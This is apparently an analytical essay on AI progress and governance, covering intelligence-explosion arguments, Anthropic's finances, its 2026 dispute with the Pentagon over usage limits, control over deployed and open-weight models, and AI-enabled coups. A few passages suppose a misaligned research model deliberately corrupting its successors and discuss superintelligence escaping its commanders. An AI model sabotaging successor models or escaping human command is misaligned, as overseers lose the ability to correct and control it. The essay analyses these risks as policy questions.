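The philosopher David Thorstad makes the best-known general case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025). Rendall and colleagues, who take the possibility seriously, say the paper may be one of the two strongest pieces on the other side. Thorstad argues that the burden of proof lies with people who predict a long period of accelerating growth, because such growth is rare and something usually stops it. Good ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and hardware eventually runs into physical limits.

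Computer chips are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, calculates that keeping up the usual rate of progress in chips took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Even so, the growth equation puts chips well inside the accelerating range. Research effort doubled about four times while the number of components on a chip doubled about 21 times, and steady growth under those conditions implies that λ is about five times β. This calculation favors acceleration because it leaves out what companies spent on increasingly expensive factories. For the productivity of the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found a ratio of about one third, which would mean that growth fades. Predicting whether AI progress would accelerate therefore requires measuring how fast ideas get harder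 to find in AI software.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess. Ord replies, in effect, that this depends on the scale. Elo ratings measure chess strength on a logarithmic scale, so while programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Intelligence has no agreed scale, so we can't tell which description is right. This weakens Thorstad's objection and, equally, any claim that a rising benchmark curve shows an intelligence explosion.

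Thorstad has the stronger argument about the burden of proof. The case for an intelligence explosion rests on an equation with uncertain parameters and less than a year of unusual data, which is enough evidence to take the possibility seriously but not to predict it.

### How fast the loop can run

Ord accepts that an explosion may be possible but thinks its most extreme form is less likely than the equation suggests. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a developer has to design a model, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and proves that capability can't reach infinity by a fixed date unless it shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

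An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why. Suppose AIs that do research need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If each doubling must take at least three months, because factories need that long to make new chips, speed doubles only five times in those four years, a 32-fold gain. It then grows sixteenfold a year until some other limit applies.

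A model can already rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but Ord expects such changes to soon stop yielding gains if the model itself stays the same. Better training methods take months, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. Ord therefore suggests that growth might speed up as AI takes over the research, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. It could level off well short of perfect intelligence, for instance because there is too little training data on some subjects or no automatic way to score a model's answers in them.

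None of this would make the process safe. Even if progress sped up tenfold and then held steady, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, and Ord expects AI capability to speed up more than safety research or a company's deliberation. Larger jumps between models would also leave less time to learn from the faults of moderately powerful ones. If a misaligned model were doing the research, it could deliberately corrupt its successors.

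Faster progress would also turn the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. A rival six months behind has a model about 70% as capable as the leader's if capability doubles every year, but only about 13% as capable if it doubles every two months. Even if such a gap would not let one state dominate the others, developers who expect it have a strong reason to automate their own research first. They also have a reason to keep their best models for that research and sell customers weaker ones.

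Outsiders would have trouble telling how far this had gone. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens next. If a model's capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth is speeding up, but capability may still be finite at every future date. Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the loop was getting shorter.

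## How the buyers' money reaches developers, and how much of the push it explains

AI that does AI research still needs computers, and frontier developers pay for theirs with money from customers and investors. The second step in the argument about competition depends on armies, banks and laboratories supplying enough of that money to change what developers build.

### From a sale to a stronger model

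A developer can own the chips that supply its compute or rent them from a company such as Google or Amazon. It uses them to answer customers' queries, run experiments and train the models it releases, so customers and researchers compete for the same chips.

Suppose a bank has an AI agent check loan files. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens (fragments of words) it reads and $20 per million it writes, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors. A run in which the agent reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 therefore costs the bank $6. If the bank runs it 10,000 times a month, the developer receives $60,000 a month. Part of this pays for the chips that ran the agent, and anything left can go to research.

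The sale can also help the developer raise far more than $60,000 from investors. If sales keep doubling, investors expect larger ones next year, so they buy shares or lend money. The developer can then order data centres years in advance. When these open, its researchers can run more and larger experiments, which may produce a model good enough to check mortgages as well, leading the bank to buy more.

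Any of these steps can fail. The experiments may find nothing, or rivals may force prices down. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue had grown from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Both rose roughly tenfold, which is consistent with revenue funding the computing capacity. But it doesn't show that revenue caused the growth in capacity, because extra capacity also lets a developer serve customers it would otherwise have to turn away.

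### What Anthropic's accounts show

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from an amended filing. With the half-year results in Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, and Sacra's figures for compute, 2026 looks like this in billions of dollars:

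| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 4.7 | 3.4 | −1.7 |
| April to June | 11.6 | 5.6 | +1.0 |
| July to September | 17.0 | 9.9 | −0.6 |

Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute ordered years ahead, and on a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

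Investors have provided Anthropic with more than three times as much money this year as customers will. It raised $30 billion in February and $65 billion in May, and its initial public offering in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The total is about $176 billion, a small part of which went to existing shareholders. Customers paid $33 billion in the first nine months and, at October's pace of about $80 billion a year, will pay about $20 billion more by the end of December.

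But Anthropic has not yet spent most of the investors' money. At the end of September it held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and since January its operations had brought in $6.6 billion more than they used. Sales have been paying for Anthropic's current models, and the investors' money mostly backs computers that have not been built yet.

Anthropic's own capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of the year, because other companies build and equip most of the data centres it uses and record the spending in their own accounts. Amazon told investors in February that it expected about $200 billion of capital spending in 2026, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, expected $175 to $185 billion. Not all of this is for AI, and both companies can pay for much of it with money from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping. OpenAI has no such business,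 and raised $122 billion from investors in March.

### How much the three sectors buy

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic now takes in about $184 million a day, so the most it could have earned from its two-year contract equals about 26 hours of sales. The Trump administration has since cancelled Anthropic's contract (Minevich, 2026, *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon*).

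The Pentagon spends far more on companies that build software around the models. In August 2025 the US Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years, fifty times the limit on each developer's award. Some of that money may reach frontier developers when Palantir pays to use their models, but Palantir also has to pay its engineers and earn a profit.

When Anthropic sued the government in March 2026, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue that year from defence work alone, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. If the loss were $500 million, it would be about 1% of Anthropic's likely revenue for 2026. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its revenue comes from customers who break its rules, so it probably earns more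 from these customers than it ever earned from the Pentagon.

Science seems to be a small customer too. Sacra finds no separately disclosed, commercially significant revenue from scientific research. Anthropic's search for the new enzyme system used 210 million tokens. Even at $50 per million tokens, the list price for text written by Claude Fable 5.1, that would cost an outside laboratory only $10,500. Drug companies could run thousands of such searches, but would still have to pay for slow, expensive laboratory work on each promising result.

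Finance is probably the largest buyer of the three, because banks have big budgets and employ many programmers. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Sacra breaks revenue down by customer size and payment method, so the banks' share is unknown. The five largest customers account for about a quarter of revenue. About 11,900 customers spend at least $100,000 a year, so they are very unlikely to all be banks.

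Defence and science customers matter to developers mainly for reasons other than revenue. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to US government agencies for $1. They presumably wanted to get civil servants used to their products and to be on good terms with the government that regulates them. The national laboratories also have scientific data and equipment that a developer can't easily buy elsewhere.

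Losing a government's goodwill can cost far more than losing its contracts. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could also affect companies that sell to the Pentagon. domain-b's *Anthropic sues to block Pentagon blacklist, warns of multibillion-dollar revenue collapse* reports Rao's warning that Anthropic could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar firms. Rao thought the government's actions could cost the whole business "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Anthropic had a legal interest in making the harm sound large, but it repeated the warning in its prospectus to investors, who would have preferred to hear that the harm was small. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the dispute could lead other customers to delay buying or to demand extra protection in their contracts.

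### Banks as lenders and arrangers

Banks and investment firms supply AI developers with far more money as financiers than they are likely to pay as customers. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led the 22 banks that handled Anthropic's share sale. The lenders and funds that financed its earlier rounds included BlackRock, Fidelity, the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar, and an arm of the hedge fund company D. E. Shaw. D. E. Shaw might also want Claude for its own trading.

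A data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana shows how the borrowing works. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital set up a joint company to own the site. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the company. Bond investors lent most of the roughly $27 billion the project needed, in a deal arranged by Morgan Stanley. Meta rents the site, and its rent repays the lenders. The leases initially run for only four years, but if Meta leaves early it may have to make up part of any fall in the site's value. This arrangement lets Meta avoid borrowing the whole cost itself, while the lenders have a tenant with large advertising profits.

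Banks compete for this business to earn fees and interest. A bank could earn these without using AI itself, and would finance a pipeline just as readily if the return were the same. This competition helps pay for frontier AI, but the original argument describes a different mechanism, in which banks buy AI because they fear a rival with a better model.

### The deadlines that come with the money

By November Anthropic had promised suppliers about $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. About $447.5 billion of that is due before 2031, an average of $105 billion a year, while sales in October were running at about $80 billion a year. Anthropic can cover the difference from its reserves for a while, but eventually its sales have to grow.

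Anthropic's customers have promised it very little, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that they can leave at any time. At the end of September, signed contracts guaranteed Anthropic $13.8 billion of future revenue, about 1.5% of what it had promised to suppliers. Some of the supply contracts are flexible. For example, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for a data centre in Memphis, and either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. But Anthropic must pay 70% of the $630 billion in seven large contracts that Tully examined, whether or not it uses the computers.

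These bills make delay expensive. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month, and the safety team wants three more months to test it. The developer would give up $3 billion by waiting, and would still have to pay for its data centres in the meantime. Under the race models' assumptions, precautions slow a developer down. Fixed bills make that lost speed more expensive, even if no rival is close behind.

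A stock-market listing adds a deadline every three months, when the company publishes its results. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that the listing will force Anthropic to choose between its research programme and results that please investors. The pressure may be weaker at Anthropic than at most listed companies, because public shareholders have almost no say in running it. But they can still sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it harder to raise money and to keep staff who are paid partly in shares. Buyers in November paid $83 a share, above the range of $70 to $78 given a day earlier in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). A valuation that high depends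 on a great deal of growth.

Debt could also slow the race. If sales fell short of expectations, lenders would charge more interest or refuse to lend, and a developer with large fixed bills would have to cut other spending. It might cut research, but it might cut safety work first, since customers wouldn't notice.

### Whether money buys capability

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. His account weakens the link between money and capability, because it means developers found ways to get more from the same compute in training. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said much the same that day, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Both have an interest in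 making a newly listed company look efficient, but they also know what its models cost.

Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Kaplan and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, performs perhaps 400 trillion useful operations a second, so 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that would cost roughly $200 million, or 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

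At Anthropic, sales do not appear to produce smarter models simply by paying for ever larger training runs. The rest of the compute goes to customers and to research, including the experiments that find better algorithms. Epoch AI similarly estimated that most of the roughly $7 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024 went to research, and that only a small part of that research spending went to the final training of released models. Even so, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

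The importance of money therefore depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on experiments. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for 60 to 80% of AI progress. Suppose the true share is 70%, and a year's progress is worth a tenfold increase in training compute. These shares apply to the logarithm of the gain, so better algorithms contribute a factor of five (10^0.7) and everything else a factor of two. If spending stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the year's gain would be fivefold. If half of the algorithmic progress also depended on growing budgets for experiments, the gain would be about 2.2-fold (10^0.35).

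There is reason to think that some of it does. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements are worth more at larger scale. In an example with made-up numbers, a technique makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. A poorer developer might test it in a small run, see a 10% gain and move on, while a richer one would discover the fourfold gain by testing it in a very large run.

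I would not read Kaplan as showing that money is unimportant.

### If the three sectors stopped buying

Anthropic's experience in 2026 came close to testing this. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. Its revenue then rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. The test is imperfect because revenue might have risen even more without the dispute, and because Anthropic fought the government's measures in court with some success. But losing the Pentagon's business clearly didn't leave the company short of money.

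Losing all three sectors would hurt Anthropic more. Suppose finance provides 20% of its revenue, science 5% and defence 3%, which are guesses and probably high. Without those customers, revenue in the third quarter would have been $12.2 billion instead of $17.0 billion, still slightly more than in the second quarter. If the remaining customers kept increasing their spending at the rates seen since the summer, Anthropic would make up the loss in three to five months.

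In the short run, research might even speed up, because Anthropic could give its researchers the chips that used to serve banks. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI by doing the reverse, moving compute from capability research to uses such as serving customers. Their example is an imaginary developer that uses 19% of its compute for customers and 64% for capability research. If customer use fell by 28% and the freed chips went to research, research would have about 8% more compute.

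The larger effect would come through investors, who might take the loss of three sectors as a sign that AI was less useful than they had thought. Anthropic could then struggle to pay for the data centres it has ordered. If banks and investment funds also stopped financing AI, developers without another source of profit would have to slow sharply, though Google could go on for longer.

But other businesses would keep buying. Customers Anthropic had a year ago now spend about nine times as much, and the accounting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. Consumers matter more to OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by August. These buyers also reward better models. Sacra notes that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI, and move work between them when a new release does a particular job better. Each developer therefore has to keep up with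 the other to hold on to this work.

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic already wanted to build powerful AI when they had nothing to sell. In May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that the development of AI almost certainly could not be stopped, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long warned about the dangers of AI, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. The founders could not have funded today's data centres on belief alone, but their beliefs explain why these companies were racing before the large customers arrived.

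Competition between developers is now a reason to hurry in its own right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as getting AI to improve itself, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In the filing, Anthropic also says it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. If armies, banks and laboratories cancelled their contracts, Anthropic would have less money for that plan but would still face the same rivals.

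## Who commands the systems: companies, governments and customers

Losing the Pentagon's business did little harm to Anthropic's sales. The loss came from a dispute in which the company and the Pentagon each wanted the final say over what the military could use Claude for.

### The two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of its terms, which were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and fires without a person's approval.

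Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits. Once it had handed a model to the department or a contractor, it could not read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off, so the department could have broken the terms without Anthropic finding out. Anthropic did control training, which can make a model refuse some requests wherever it runs.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic that it had to drop all restrictions before Claude could join GenAI.mil. In his January memorandum, Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

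Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon can already collect people's social media posts and concealed-carry permits, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). If an analyst can read 100 such files a day, reading a million would take 40 years of work. A model could do it in a night, which would remove a practical limit on surveillance without any change in the law.

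The Pentagon objected on practical and constitutional grounds. A senior official told Axios that the two categories had wide grey areas, and that the department could not negotiate each use with a supplier or have Claude unexpectedly block one (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). An officer with ten minutes to answer an attack can't wait for a company's approval, but Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception.

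The constitutional objection was that elected leaders, not company executives, decide how the military fights. Thayer (2026) makes a milder objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Amodei agreed that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

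Both sides had a reasonable case, but a contract was a poor way to settle the dispute. A law on autonomous weapons or AI surveillance would bind every supplier and every administration. Europe has no general answer either, since the European Union's AI Act excludes defence, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

### From the ultimatum to the label

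Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats conflicted, because the second treated as essential a supplier that the first treated as too dangerous to use.

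Anthropic refused on 26 February, saying it "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received his letter, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

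### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The results differed largely because the laws are worded differently. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on nearly all its claims. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. By the time she ruled, the government had backed away from the claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still said it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised it in the press. Lin found that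 the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. She saw several signs that nobody really feared sabotage: the threat to compel Anthropic's services, Michael's email of 4 March and the government's continuing talks with the company about Mythos. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, read the 2018 law differently and ruled for the department by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In April it had refused to suspend the label while the case went on, weighing what it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" against judicial interference in a war, as MeriTalk reported.

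Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on Anthropic's admissions that it trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad, reportedly the raid on Caracas, and those questions left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail.

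Anthropic had replied that it has no remote switch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the majority's answer that Anthropic shapes each new version in training, and that the department can't use models that stay "trapped in amber". Good intentions made no difference, because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

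Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberate, deceptive subversion, because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, an American company openly enforcing its own contract did not fit that meaning. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, describes a similar danger for other contractors.

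The majority is right that training gives a developer influence over a model it can no longer access, but its factual case is weaker than it sounds. Claude's best-documented refusals came in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. Before the department acted, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation abroad. The department also tests each new version before using it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But that description applies equally to the models that replaced Claude.

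On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not ruled on the request by mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the label under the 2018 law stands, so contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the department but can use it in the rest of their business.

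### Replacing Claude

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff in a memo, which soon leaked, that the agreement's "safety layer" was "safety theater".

The Pentagon took about seven months to move off Claude. In March American forces were using it in the war with Iran, and the department's AI chief expected to need more than a month just to begin the change (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Scientific American explained that staff had to remove Claude from one system at a time, and that every replacement needed security approval before it could handle classified data. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work, including all of Maven, had moved by 10 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026)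 also reports his claim that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites a BBC report of 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, after missing an end-of-August target.

Palantir's technology chief said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He and Michael both had reasons to say so, and nobody has published a comparison of the systems' performance before and after.

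After the episode, Michael said the department had been wrong to rely on a single model, since the leader in AI changes every month. That reason had little to do with Anthropic's limits. But an army with several suppliers can always use the best current model and doesn't have to accept any one supplier's conditions.

### What each side could do to the other

Anthropic could refuse because nearly all its revenue came from other customers. A developer that depended on military contracts would have found it much harder to refuse. The department had other suppliers, so it could exclude Anthropic. The label threatened more of Anthropic's business than the lost contract did, and it showed the remaining developers what might happen to them if they refused.

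Competition weakened the developers' side most. A limit on military use holds only if every developer with a good enough model insists on it. If four developers each have an independent 70% chance of holding firm, the chance that all four do is 24%. Some employees of OpenAI and Google who saw this filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, while their employers supplied the department.

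The exclusion was weakest where Anthropic had something rivals could not match. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, used Mythos while the label was in force. If one developer had a large and lasting lead, its bargaining position would be far stronger, and a government would have more reason to use compulsion.

We can learn little about superintelligence from the episode. Claude took no part in the dispute, and nobody has reported that it resisted removal. Engineers replaced it slowly and with paperwork, as they would any other deeply embedded software. Both sides assumed that whoever won the right to command the system would be able to do so. That assumption mostly holds for the models of 2026, but it might not hold for a superintelligence.

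### Who could order a model withdrawn

If a developer discovers that a model it has released is dangerous, someone has to order it taken offline, even though the developer will lose revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors. Developers differ a good deal in who can give that order and who can overrule a chief executive who refuses to.

| Developer | Who could order withdrawal | Who could overrule them |
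|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive | The board, most of whose members a trust elects |
| OpenAI | The chief executive | The board, which a nonprofit foundation appoints |
| xAI | Elon Musk, who runs its owner, SpaceX | In practice, nobody at the company |
| Google | The chief executive | The board, and behind it the two founders |
| Chinese developers | The chief executive | Regulators and the Communist Party |

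Anthropic's arrangement is the most elaborate. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. Fortune described the structure in October 2026, in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* The founders lose their 50.1% vote if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment can change it. On paper, trustees with no shares to protect could replace directors who kept a dangerous model on sale, though they have never had to try.

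OpenAI's history is a reason to doubt that a board's legal powers give it control in practice. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board was gone. Under a restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can halt the release of a new model. To do so, the committee would need the staff to support the decision, or at least not oppose it.

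SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026, and Musk has long held most of the votes in SpaceX. He alone can therefore decide whether to withdraw Grok, and could do so in an afternoon. Google's parent, Alphabet, is publicly traded, but ordinary shareholders cannot outvote its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, whose shares carry ten votes each and give them a little over half the total.

Chinese companies have chief executives and investors too, but the state can overrule them without owning a share. Since 2023, developers of public generative AI services have had to pass security reviews, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. A 2017 law obliges all organisations to assist national intelligence work. In November 2020, regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's record share sale two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had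 criticised them. A Chinese developer that publicly refused a military demand, as Anthropic did, would take a much greater risk.

Any government can also block a service in its own territory, as Italy did with ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. A data centre's owner can cut its power, and SpaceX owns one of the data centres Anthropic uses as well as a direct rival to Anthropic. A customer that uses a model over the internet depends on the developer, the data centre's owner and the government, but one with a copy on its own machines, as the Pentagon had, depends on the developer only for the next version.

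### When the state takes over

A government that wants more control than a contract gives it can run AI development itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because officials would not leave such a weapon to start-ups.

The president's most readily available power is the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use. It lets the government make companies accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. A developer could therefore have to supply the military with compute and models before its other customers. No court has decided whether the act could also force a company to make something it does not sell, such as a model retrained without its refusals.

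Seizing a company outright is harder. President Truman took over the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. With that authority he might have succeeded. The government ran the railways from 1917 to 1920 under an act of Congress, and in 1946 Congress gave the government a monopoly on nuclear materials and made nuclear information secret by default. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and at its November share price Anthropic alone would have cost more than the American defence budget for 2025.

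Milder measures might give a government most of what it wants. It can buy shares, as the US government did in August 2025 when it took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. It can also restrict exports, classify research, require security clearances for staff, or become a customer that a company depends on. None of these requires Congress to vote on taking over an AI company, so control could pass to the government without anyone deciding that it should.

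A takeover would also have limits. Soldiers can guard the data centres and the model files, but much of the knowledge of how to build the next model is in the heads of a few thousand researchers, who can resign. The argument for a takeover is that a state can protect models from theft better than a company can, and that a single national project would not have to race domestic rivals. The argument against is that one person would control the developer, the regulator and the army, and no independent organisation could refuse that person's orders.

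### Models that nobody can recall

Everything so far assumes that someone controls who has the model. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on 4 November. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by 3 December the model led the open-weight models on an independent index. If Moonshot found a dangerous fault in it, the company could close its own service and delete its own files, but every copy that others had downloaded would keep working.

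Whoever owns a copy of a model commands it. They can run it offline, where nobody else sees the prompts, and train it further so that it stops refusing requests. A licence can forbid certain uses, but researchers linked to the Chinese military adapted Meta's Llama even though its terms banned military use. Like Anthropic's two limits, a licence works only if the user is willing to honour it, and the developer may not know who the user is.

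A developer's last chance to control a model is therefore before release. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the precaution removed a small part of the new ability, and a skilled user could try to train that part back in.

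Governments keep a little leverage over the largest open models because these need expensive servers. Regulators could require cloud companies to refuse certain uses, but they could not bind owners of private machines abroad. Similarly, Beijing can give orders to Moonshot, but not to a company in Ohio that has already downloaded Moonshot's model.

### Seizing power with AI

Publishing a model's weights looks reckless if the main danger is misuse by strangers, but better if the main danger is the people who would otherwise keep the model to themselves. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state.

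Their argument starts from the fact that seizing power has always required help. Soldiers must obey and officials must keep the government running, so an attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow had tanks in the streets and the head of the KGB on their side, but the coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building. If AI systems can fight, spy, plan and administer as well as people can, a leader no longer needs the consent of soldiers and officials.

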